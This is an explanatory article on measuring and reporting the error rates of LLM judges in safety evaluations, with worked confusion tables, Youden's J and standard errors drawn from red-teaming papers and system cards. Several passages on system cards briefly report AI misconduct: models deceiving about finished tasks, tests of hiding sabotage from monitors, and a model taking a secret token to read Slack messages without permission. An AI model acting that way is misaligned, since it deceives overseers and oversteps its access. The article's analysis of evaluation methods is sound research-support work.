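# Reporting precision and per-category error rates in safety evaluations judged by language models

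## What does an LLM judge do in a safety evaluation?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a response to a prompt. AI companies and academic researchers run safety evaluations to measure how often an LLM, called the target model, produces harmful material, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. One evaluation can yield thousands of responses, which are slow and expensive for people to read. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, the judge, to label each response safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" label is called a flag, and the evaluators publish the share of responses that the judge flagged.

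The published share depends on both the target model and the judge. The target looks more dangerous than it is if the judge mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, and safer if the judge overlooks harmful responses.

LLM judges are common in safety evaluations. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output. Sixty-six of the papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. To judge success, 39 papers use a trained classifier, 35 use an LLM judge and only 13 use human annotators. Many papers combine methods, so these counts overlap.

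### From prompt to published figure

The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models' safeguards hold up against changes in writing style, follows a typical sequence. The researchers sent their prompts to 31 target models and stored the responses word for word. Three general chat models then judged the responses using the same written instructions. Under those instructions, a refusal is safe, and a response is unsafe if it contains instructions or technical details that enable harm, or if it goes along with an unsafe request by offering advice or workarounds. The majority verdict became the label, and humans reviewed the cases that the judges left unclear.

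The flag rate is the number of flagged responses divided by the total number of responses. Reports use various names for it, and some instead give the share of responses that passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, gives this share as a "safe completion rate", and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives it as a "harmless rate". A harmless rate of 99% therefore corresponds to a flag rate of 1%.

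Readers usually want to know the unsafe rate, which is the share of responses that are truly unsafe under the stated policy. This rate therefore depends on what the policy counts as unsafe. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, uses a policy based on the substance of the response. A response counts as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that directly helps with it, even when it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this". A response that opens with "Sure" but then delivers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

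Other evaluators count different responses as harmful, and few papers specify which. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues also ran eight automated evaluators from this literature on the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two target models. Depending on the evaluator and the target model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%; a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Some of that spread comes from different definitions and some from error.

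Measured error rates also depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its main test set from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change between releases.

### Chat models and trained classifiers

Two common kinds of judge are general chat models given a grading prompt and models trained specifically to classify content, like those companies use for moderation. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses both kinds in its panel of seven judges. Two are versions of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation classifier, and four are general models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a grading prompt. The seventh, StrongReject, scores responses on a continuous scale against a rubric.

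If a judge gives scores, evaluators need a cutoff to decide which responses count as flagged, and the choice of cutoff can change the result a good deal. Wan and colleagues had one judge rate responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

General chat models are flexible and can explain their verdicts, but those verdicts change with the wording of the grading prompt. Some models also decline to judge unsafe material. When Xie and colleagues asked one small chat model to reason step by step before giving a verdict, it often declined because the unsafe request triggered its safeguards. Classifiers are faster and cheaper to run, but each one applies the definition of harm it was trained on.

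Xie and colleagues compared the options against human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o with a grading prompt reached 0.79. Mistral-7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.54 with a prompt and 0.81 after training on 2,640 of the team's human-labelled examples. Llama Guard 2, used without further training, reached 0.39. These are 2024 models, and the trained judges had an advantage because their training and test examples came from the same set of requests. Still, the comparison suggests that training a judge helps mainly when the training follows the same rule as the evaluation.

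### A risky prompt is not an unsafe response

Either kind of judge can go wrong by reacting to the topic of a conversation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk in a query from a violation in the response. Refusing a plainly harmful request is safe, while a question that looks educational can draw an unsafe answer full of operational detail.

Models often respond safely to risky prompts. The team wrote 538 risky questions and statements in Chinese and gave them to four target models. Only 0.93% to 3.35% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the model. Disguising the same content with role-play, encodings and similar tricks raised the unsafe share to between 11.68% and 30.05%. A judge that considered only the prompt would have flagged nearly every response in both cases.

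An evaluator that judges only the response can still wrongly flag refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the eight evaluators compared by Wan and colleagues, judges only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. For one of the two target models, it flagged 34 responses that the human annotator had not counted as successful attacks, and 32 of them were refusals.

### Four counts from 500 outputs

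Evaluators measure how often a judge errs by comparing its verdicts with human ones on the same outputs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SARSteer* for their defence for audio-language models, which accept speech as input and answer in text. Their judge was the trained Mistral-7B model from SORRY-Bench. They drew 500 responses covering five target models, each with and without the defence, and added some responses to two stronger kinds of attack. Annotators labelled every response safe or unsafe without knowing which model had written it, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

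| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: unsafe** | 183 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) | 186 |
| **Humans: safe** | 43 (false positives) | 271 (true negatives) | 314 |
| **Total** | 226 | 274 | 500 |

As in a medical test, "positive" means that the judge reported what it was checking for, in this case an unsafe output. A true positive is an unsafe output that the judge flagged, and a true negative is a safe output that it passed. The other two counts are errors. A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe output that the judge flagged, and a false negative, or miss, is an unsafe output that it passed.

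The judge flagged 226 of the 500 outputs (45.2%), while the humans found 186 unsafe (37.2%). The difference of eight percentage points is the judge's 43 false alarms minus its three misses, as a share of 500. Neither percentage describes any single target model, since the sample mixes five of them under different conditions. The judge and the humans agreed on 90.8% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.81, which most readers would consider good, but the judge's unsafe rate was still eight points higher because most of its errors were false alarms.

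In all 43 false alarms, the target model clearly refused and then gave harmless material on the same subject, explaining why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what legitimate alternatives existed. Lin and colleagues attribute the flags to surface cues of topic. The SORRY-Bench rule tells a judge to look past an opening refusal, but it also requires that what follows directly help with the unsafe request. These outputs don't meet that second condition, so the flags were also wrong by the judge's own rule. These errors do not average out as the sample grows, because the same type of response keeps producing them.

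Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack success rates in their paper are upper bounds on the true rates. The counts support this for the sample as a whole. The paper calls the judge's bias "strictly one-sided", but the judge missed three unsafe outputs, so the counts do not guarantee that each separate rate is an upper bound. The paper also gives the false negative rate as 3/500, which divides the misses by all outputs, including the 314 safe ones. Only the 186 unsafe outputs can be false negatives, so the rate is 3/186, or 1.6%.

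### Reference labels, calibration sets and harm categories

The human verdicts in the table are reference labels, the verdicts that evaluators treat as correct when they score a judge. Humans also mislabel outputs, but scoring requires a fixed standard. Language models can help produce reference labels. Yang and colleagues had three strong language models label all 37,660 of their records and sent the disagreements to a fourth. Human experts then inspected between 20% and 80% of the cases, checking a larger share where the models had disagreed more, and the experts' verdicts overrode the models'.

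A calibration set, such as the 500 outputs above, is a collection of outputs that have both a reference label and a judge verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use such a set in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction, and then apply the estimates to a much larger test set that no human has read. They do this because the raw share from an imperfect judge is generally higher or lower than the true one.

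A harm category is a class of unsafe content that the policy names, such as violence or self-harm. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten prompts each. Xie and colleagues chose equal numbers after examining ten earlier datasets and finding that topics such as fraud were represented nearly three times as much as self-harm. An overall flag rate is an average over whatever mix of categories the prompts contain.

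### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

The responses in an evaluation are a sample, and a new sample from the same target models would give slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If we repeated the sampling 100 times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. For 226 flags in 500 outputs, the interval for the flag rate is about 41% to 50%, assuming the outputs were a simple random sample.

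The humans' figure of 37.2% falls outside that interval because the judge's errors shift the whole range. The interval describes the rate at which this judge flags outputs, and it accounts only for random variation in which outputs were sampled. Collecting ten times as many outputs would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the humans' figure.

Intervals need more care when failures are rare. Anthropic tested its models on 300 election-related prompts that violate its usage policy. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a harmless rate of 99.67%, or about one failure in 300, with a margin of 0.66 points either way. Adding the margin gives an impossible rate of more than 100%. Several other Claude models scored 100%, and those scores have no margin.

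For a perfect score, the upper bound can be estimated with the rule of three from medical statistics. If an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. With 300 prompts, each run once, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so a model that scores 100% could still fail on one in every hundred prompts of the same kind. Lin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.00% for one of their target models on 520 spoken requests, which gives an upper bound of nearly 0.6%.

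The shortcut somewhat overstates the bound in small samples. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for early medical trials. For 300 trials it is 0.99%, almost the same as the shortcut's 1%. For ten trials it is 26%, while the shortcut gives 30%. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each category, so a model that refuses every prompt in a category could still have an unsafe rate of one in four.

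The medical guide also warns readers to check how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero events, and the same applies to judges. Zero flags in 300 responses gives an upper bound of 1% on the flag rate. If the judge misses half of all unsafe responses, the same result allows an unsafe rate of about 2%.

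## What do precision and the false-alarm rate each tell a reader?

The four counts that Lin and colleagues obtained from 500 outputs yield four rates. The denominator of each rate is the number of outputs the judge flagged, the number that were safe, or the number that were unsafe.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the 500 outputs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | true positives ÷ all flagged outputs | 183/226 = 81.0% | If the judge flags an output, how likely is it to be unsafe? |
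| **False-alarm rate** | false positives ÷ all safe outputs | 43/314 = 13.7% | If an output is safe, how likely is the judge to flag it? |
| **Recall** | true positives ÷ all unsafe outputs | 183/186 = 98.4% | If an output is unsafe, how likely is the judge to flag it? |
| **Miss rate** | false negatives ÷ all unsafe outputs | 3/186 = 1.6% | If an output is unsafe, how likely is the judge to pass it? |

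Precision matters most to people who act on flags. A reviewer who read all 226 flagged outputs would find 183 unsafe ones and spend time on 43 harmless refusals. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes a production monitor whose highest-priority alerts page the security team, so low precision there would waste staff time. OpenAI also uses a monitor with high recall to test whether the model can hide sabotage, and accepts that this monitor's precision may be low. The tests are meant to show whether a reasonable monitor could have noticed the sabotage, and nobody has to respond to the false alarms.

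The false-alarm rate matters most to someone reading a low attack success rate. If a target model never produced an unsafe output, but the judge wrongly flagged its outputs as often as it did the 314 safe ones, the model would still have a flag rate of 13.7%. Without the false-alarm rate, a reader cannot tell how much of a published attack success rate could be due to false alarms.

Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". OpenAI's cards also use "true positive rate" and "true negative rate" for the same two quantities.

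One minus precision is the share of flags that are wrong, here 43/226, or 19.0%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the judge flags. The two are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same 43 errors, but a precision of 81% does not mean that the judge flags 19% of safe outputs.

### How precision depends on the unsafe rate

Recall is calculated only from unsafe outputs, and the false-alarm rate only from safe ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it also depends on how common each kind is.

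Let *u* be the unsafe rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. The judge correctly flags a share *r* × *u* of all outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* × (1 − *u*). These two shares add up to the flag rate, and precision is the correct share divided by the total:

precision = (*r* × *u*) ÷ (*r* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*))

For the 500 outputs, *u* is 37.2%. The judge correctly flagged 36.6% of all outputs and wrongly flagged 8.6%, so its flag rate is 45.2% and its precision is 81.0%.

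Now suppose the same judge, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, labels 10,000 outputs from a safer model, of which 2% are unsafe. It flags 197 of the 200 unsafe outputs and raises false alarms on 1,342 (13.7%) of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 197 of its 1,539 flags are correct, so precision is about 13%.

| Unsafe rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 87.8% |
| 37.2% | 45.2% | 81.0% |
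| 10% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 2% | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.0466% | 13.7% | 0.3% |

The lowest violation rate in the table comes from OpenAI's estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, based on the kinds of conversations people had with an earlier model. This is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. With the error rates of Lin and colleagues' judge, only about one flag in 300 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe output in 2,200.

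The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the judge rules on an output, the odds that it is unsafe are *u* to (1 − *u*). A flag multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which for this judge is 98.4/13.7, or about 7.2. In the original sample, the odds rise from 0.59 to 4.3, or 183 correct flags to 43 wrong ones. At an unsafe rate of 2%, they rise from 0.02 to about 0.15.

When 2% of outputs are unsafe, better recall would barely raise precision. A judge that caught every unsafe output would still have a precision of only 13%. Returning precision to 81% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 13.7% to about 0.5%.

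A precision figure therefore describes a judge on one set of outputs and does not carry over to a set with a different unsafe rate, even within the same paper. Lin and colleagues' judge flagged 51.6% of an undefended model's responses to one set of spoken requests. With the defence on, it flagged 0.58% of the same model's responses to a different set of requests. The 81% precision comes from a mixture of models and conditions, so there is no reason to expect it in either of these results.

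Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the unsafe rate in this way, but they can change for other reasons. For example, a judge's false-alarm rate cannot exceed its flag rate as long as it flags unsafe outputs more readily than safe ones, so the false-alarm rate in the 0.58% result was at most about 0.6%, far below 13.7%. This may be because the model gave fewer of the long, on-topic refusals that had misled the judge elsewhere.

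### Dividing errors by the wrong total

Authors sometimes report an error rate under a familiar name but divide by the wrong total. This mistake made little practical difference to Lin and colleagues' figure of 3/500 because their judge missed so few outputs, but it matters more in another paper.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested whether the language and tense of a harmful request affect how models respond. They took 60 requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes, and wrote each in English and Hausa with four time framings. Each of three target models answered all 480 versions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 933 of the 1,440 responses (64.8%).

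Two human experts then labelled a sample of 270 responses. Said and Sani report that the judge agreed with the human labels on 234 of them (86.7%), with a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They comment that the judge is rarely too strict and misses one violation in ten.

These figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions. A judge's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so it must lie between them. The judge disagreed with the humans on 36 of 270 responses, or 13.3%, which is higher than both published rates.

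The figures are consistent if Said and Sani divided both kinds of error by all 270 responses. The 3.7% would then be 10 false alarms and the 9.6% would be 26 misses, which add up to the 36 disagreements. Said and Sani also mention 26 cases of harm that the judge missed.

Said and Sani do not publish the full table of counts, but readers can reconstruct one from their other figures. With 10 false alarms, a precision of 94.4% means between 167 and 170 true positives. The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.692 narrows this range. Said and Sani describe it as agreement between the two experts, but a table with 167 true positives, 10 false positives, 67 true negatives and 26 false negatives gives the same value for agreement between the judge and the human labels, so the published kappa may measure that instead.

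Under this reconstruction, the humans found 193 responses unsafe and 77 safe. The next table divides the errors in both papers by each total an author might use.

| Errors | Share of all outputs | Share of the safe or unsafe outputs | Share of the flagged or passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lin and colleagues: 43 false alarms** | 8.6% | 13.7% of safe | 19.0% of flagged |
| **Lin and colleagues: 3 misses** | 0.6% | 1.6% of unsafe | 1.1% of passed |
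| **Said and Sani: 10 false alarms** | 3.7% | 13.0% of safe | 5.6% of flagged |
| **Said and Sani: 26 misses** | 9.6% | 13.5% of unsafe | 28.0% of passed |

Said and Sani's judge therefore wrongly flagged about one safe response in eight and missed about one unsafe response in seven. These rates do not depend on the kappa, because any number of true positives from 167 to 170 puts both between 13.0% and 13.5%. But because the sample has only 77 safe responses, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 7% to 22%.

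Dividing errors by all outputs makes an error rate look smaller, especially for the rarer kind of output. If 2% of outputs were unsafe, a judge that missed all of them would have a "false negative rate" of only 2%.

The reconstruction also shows that comparing precision across papers can be misleading about false-alarm rates. Said and Sani's judge and Lin and colleagues' judge have nearly the same false-alarm rate, at 13.0% and 13.7%, but their precision is 94.4% and 81.0%. Most of the gap in precision arises because 71.5% of Said and Sani's responses were unsafe, compared with 37.2% of Lin and colleagues'. At an unsafe rate of 37.2%, Said and Sani's judge would have a precision of about 80%.

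### When the flag rate is too high or too low

A false alarm adds one output to the flagged total and a miss removes one. The flag rate is therefore too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber false alarms. The size of the error is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of outputs:

flag rate − unsafe rate = (false alarms − misses) ÷ all outputs

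This accounts for the eight-point excess in Lin and colleagues' sample. In Said and Sani's sample the difference is 10 − 26, or −16 outputs. Their judge flagged 65.6% of the sample and the humans found 71.5% of it unsafe, so the flag rate is about 6 points too low.

A reader can often tell whether the flag rate overstates or understates the unsafe rate without knowing the counts. Precision times the number of flags gives the number of true positives, and so does recall times the number of unsafe outputs. The flag rate divided by the unsafe rate therefore equals recall divided by precision. The flag rate is too high when recall is higher than precision, as in Lin and colleagues' sample, and too low when precision is higher, as in Said and Sani's. Precision and recall have to come from the same set of outputs, and the result holds only for that set.

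If a judge's precision and recall are equal, its false alarms and misses cancel out, and its flag rate equals the true unsafe rate. A judge with 50% precision and 50% recall would therefore produce the correct unsafe rate even though half of its flags were wrong.

The unsafe rate can also determine whether the flag rate is too high or too low. When few outputs are unsafe, there are many safe outputs to flag by mistake and few unsafe ones to miss. For fixed error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when the unsafe rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The flag rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For Lin and colleagues' judge the balance point is about 89%, so its flag rates would be too high in almost any realistic evaluation. For Said and Sani's judge it is about 49%.

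Said and Sani describe their attack success rates as conservative lower bounds. That is reasonable for the overall rate of 64.8%, because the judge missed more responses than it wrongly flagged in the human-checked sample. It is less reasonable for the individual conditions, where the flag rate ranged from 23.3% to 91.7%.

The lowest figure comes from Claude 4.5 Opus answering Hausa prompts about the future. If the judge made errors there at the same rates as in the sample, a true unsafe rate of about 14% would produce a flag rate of 23.3%. The published figure would be too high, and only about half of the flags would be correct. Each condition has just 60 responses and the error rates are uncertain, so 14% is only an illustration, but a bound that holds for a whole evaluation may not hold for each part of it.

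### Precision and recall in developers' system cards

AI developers sometimes publish error measures for their automated judges. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the judge is a monitor that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for deception. An answer counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming that the model finished a task when it had not. On a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking.

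OpenAI estimated that the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. The proportion of flags that were correct in real use may differ from 81%, because the estimates come from a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and OpenAI does not say what share of those were deceptive.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the share of the dataset that was deceptive. The monitor flagged 84 of every 100 deceptive conversations. If half of the dataset was deceptive, a precision of 81% would mean about 20 false alarms per 100 non-deceptive conversations. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least a fifth of responses in real use, but it flagged far fewer. Either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or its non-deceptive conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. In the second case, the false-alarm rate from the dataset would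 not apply to real use.

Using 81% precision for both models would be unjustified even if few conversations in the dataset were deceptive. If 5% were deceptive, the false-alarm rate would be about 1%, and the published flag rates would correspond to true deception rates of about 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking. Precision would be about 79% for o3 but only about 50% for gpt-5-thinking, because deception would be rarer in gpt-5-thinking's conversations.

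In this scenario, flags fell by 56% from one model to the other, while actual deception fell by about 70%. The flag rates would understate the drop in deception because the monitor would raise nearly the same number of false alarms for both models. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-5-thinking deceives less would still hold.

OpenAI reports only that another judge in the same card, a model that checks answers for factual errors, agreed with humans on 75% of claims. This figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so if the human labels were correct, the rate of factual errors the judge measured in the sample could be up to 25 percentage points too high or too low. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. That is useful evidence about the direction of the disagreements, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate or a miss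 rate.

The newer GPT-6 Astra card shows that very rare flags are hard to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had a monitor grade the severity of two models' behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

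OpenAI does not report the precision of these flags. The counts show that the false-alarm rate was low. Even if all 34 flags for Astra were wrong, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of tasks. But a rate that low can still account for most of the flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 acceptable tasks, it would raise about 27 false alarms in each run. About 7 of the 34 flags for Astra would then be correct, compared with about 46 of the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

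OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases in enough detail for readers to judge them. In one, the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. The four examples show that the monitor finds real problems, but not how many of the 34 flags were correct. People would need to review all 34 to find out, which is far less work than checking 54,218 tasks. Finding the problems the monitor missed would be much harder, because people would have to search the tasks it did not flag.

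Severity 4, for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, is the extreme case. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, and OpenAI says the monitor has only ever raised one by mistake or in synthetic tests of whether it works. Its precision at this level in real use has therefore been zero so far, even though it almost never raises such a flag. The same monitor could have high precision in the synthetic tests, where OpenAI supplies the bad behaviour.

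## Which metric should decide between two judges?

An evaluator choosing between two judges can score both on the same calibration set. The choice is easy if one judge has both higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate. Often, though, one judge catches more unsafe outputs and the other raises fewer false alarms, so the evaluator needs a rule for weighing missed unsafe outputs against false alarms.

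In an example from their work at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025) scored two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 (8.3%) were unsafe.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs flagged (true positives) | 63 | 47 |
| Unsafe outputs missed (false negatives) | 20 | 36 |
| Safe outputs flagged (false positives) | 133 | 69 |
| Safe outputs passed (true negatives) | 784 | 848 |
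| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the judge labels correctly. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, calculated as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unsafe outputs and one for finding safe outputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. The paper does not report kappa, but readers can calculate it from the counts.

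Judge A found 16 more unsafe outputs than judge B and raised 64 more false alarms. Judge A has higher balanced accuracy, but judge B scores higher on precision, accuracy, both F1 scores and kappa. Collot and colleagues argue that judge A is the right choice.

### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Their argument starts from the purpose of most evaluations, which is to compare the unsafe rates of several target models. With *u*, *r* and *f* again standing for the unsafe rate, recall and the false-alarm rate, the earlier formula for the flag rate rearranges to:

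flag rate = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *u*

If the judge has the same error rates on two models, *f* cancels when we subtract one flag rate from the other:

difference in flag rates = (*r* − *f*) × difference in unsafe rates

The factor *r* − *f* is called Youden's J, after the statistician who proposed it for medical tests in 1950. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, so it gives every model the same flag rate on average.

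Suppose 5% of one model's outputs are unsafe and 15% of another's. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and would flag about 17.6% and 23.7% of their outputs, a difference of 6.1 percentage points. Judge B has a J of 0.49 and would show a difference of 4.9 points. Both judges understate the true difference of 10 points, but judge A understates it less.

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because its scale resembles that of ordinary accuracy.

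### Objections to accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa

Collot and colleagues want a metric that does not change with the share of unsafe outputs in the calibration set, keeps its meaning if "safe" becomes the positive label, and accounts for both false positives and false negatives. The first requirement matters because unsafe outputs are expensive to collect, so their share often reflects what was available.

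The next table shows how much the mix of safe and unsafe outputs can affect a judge's scores. It takes the judge that Lin and colleagues checked against 500 human labels and compares its scores on that sample with the scores it would get if only 2% of outputs were unsafe and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

| Metric | 37.2% unsafe | 2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.87 |
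| Precision | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Accuracy barely changes in this example, but it has a different weakness. A judge can score well by favouring the common label. In the 1,000-output example, a judge that flagged nothing would be 91.7% accurate, more than either real judge.

Precision fails the label test because it changes when safe outputs are treated as the positives. It then measures the share of passed outputs that are truly safe, which for Lin and colleagues' judge is 98.9% instead of 81.0%. F1 also depends on which label is positive, and it ignores true negatives. If that judge had correctly passed another 1,000 safe outputs, its false-alarm rate would have fallen from 13.7% to 3.3% without any change in F1. Macro-F1 treats the two labels alike but still depends on the mix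 of safe and unsafe outputs.

Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should score a judge on accuracy against the truth, though they consider kappa's correction for chance useful for comparing two annotators when neither is the standard. When unsafe outputs are rare, two labellers who mostly say "safe" will often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even if the judge has low error rates.

The share of unsafe items in the calibration set can also change which judge has the higher accuracy. If the error rates of judges A and B stay fixed, judge B is more accurate when less than about 27% of the set is unsafe, and judge A is more accurate above that level. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy whatever the share.

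### A simulation of 100,000 choices

Collot and colleagues also tested the metrics by simulation. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they created three judges with random recall and false-alarm rates and five target models with unsafe rates between 1% and 50%. Each judge labelled outputs from all five models. The best judge was the one whose flag rates ordered the most pairs of models correctly. The researchers then used each metric, computed on a separate calibration set, to pick a judge.

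| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A loss of 0.033 means that the chosen judge's share of correctly ordered pairs was 3.3 percentage points lower than the best judge's. The main text gives 200 outputs per model and 800 calibration examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. Balanced accuracy also ranked first when the researchers varied the sample sizes, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the ranking of the metrics.

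The choice of simulated judges matters more. Recall and the false-alarm rate were each drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were more likely to flag a safe output than an unsafe one. Few evaluators would consider using such a judge. Only one judge in 20 had a false-alarm rate below 5%. The researchers tested calibration sets with as few as 0.5% unsafe outputs, but they describe no variation in which the target models were rarely unsafe.

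### What Youden's J leaves out

J describes how much of a true difference remains in the flag rates, but not how much those rates vary by chance. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can fairly easily undo the shrinkage by subtracting *f* from the flag rate and dividing by J, which gives an estimate of the unsafe rate. But dividing by J also enlarges the random variation, which the evaluator can't reduce without collecting more outputs.

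The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. For a flag rate *p* and *n* outputs, the standard error of the corrected unsafe rate is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ (J × √*n*)

Patrone and Kearsley (2022) apply the square of the same formula to medical tests in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*. They choose which test results to count as positive by minimising the whole expression rather than maximising J alone. A high J reduces the error, but so does a flag rate close to zero, which requires few false alarms.

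In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 outputs were unsafe. Judge A flagged 50 of the unsafe outputs and 20 safe ones, while judge B flagged 40 unsafe outputs and no safe ones. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because its balanced accuracy is slightly higher. They do not calculate standard errors, but applying the formula to their counts gives judge B the smaller standard error.

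| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 25% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 0% |
| Youden's J | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Standard error per output if 20% are unsafe | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Standard error per output if 1% are unsafe | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Dividing the values in the last two rows by √*n*, where *n* is the number of outputs, gives the standard error. With 10,000 outputs and a true unsafe rate of 1%, the standard error would be 0.72 percentage points for judge A and 0.22 for judge B, so judge A would need more than ten times as many outputs to match judge B. Judge B would raise about 20 flags, all correct, while judge A would raise about 25 correct flags and 250 false alarms. Chance variation in the number of false alarms would hide much of the signal in judge A's results.

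The same problem affects comparisons between models, which is the use Collot and colleagues have in mind. Suppose two models each produce 5,000 outputs, and one is unsafe 1% of the time and the other 2%. Judge A would flag fewer outputs from the safer model only about three-quarters of the time, compared with about 96% for judge B.

These calculations treat the error rates as known. Judge B raised no false alarms on 800 safe outputs, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.375%. Its standard error per output at a 1% unsafe rate would then be 0.38, still about half of judge A's. Correcting judge B's flag rate for its low recall also means multiplying the rate by five, so the estimate would be badly wrong if recall were different on a new model.

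In the example where 8.3% of outputs are unsafe, the formula gives a standard error per output of 0.647 for judge A and 0.652 for judge B, so judge A has a tiny advantage. Judge B would do better if less than about 7% of outputs were unsafe. Collot and colleagues' choice is therefore reasonable for that example, but the large gap in balanced accuracy, 0.81 for judge A against 0.75 for judge B, exaggerates judge A's advantage for measuring an unsafe rate.

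### The paper's limitations and the Matthews correlation

Collot and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In their limitations section, they warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can still have lower precision or more false alarms, and they recommend looking at the full table of counts. They also note that statistical correction greatly reduces the number of human labels needed only if the judge's scores correlate strongly with the truth.

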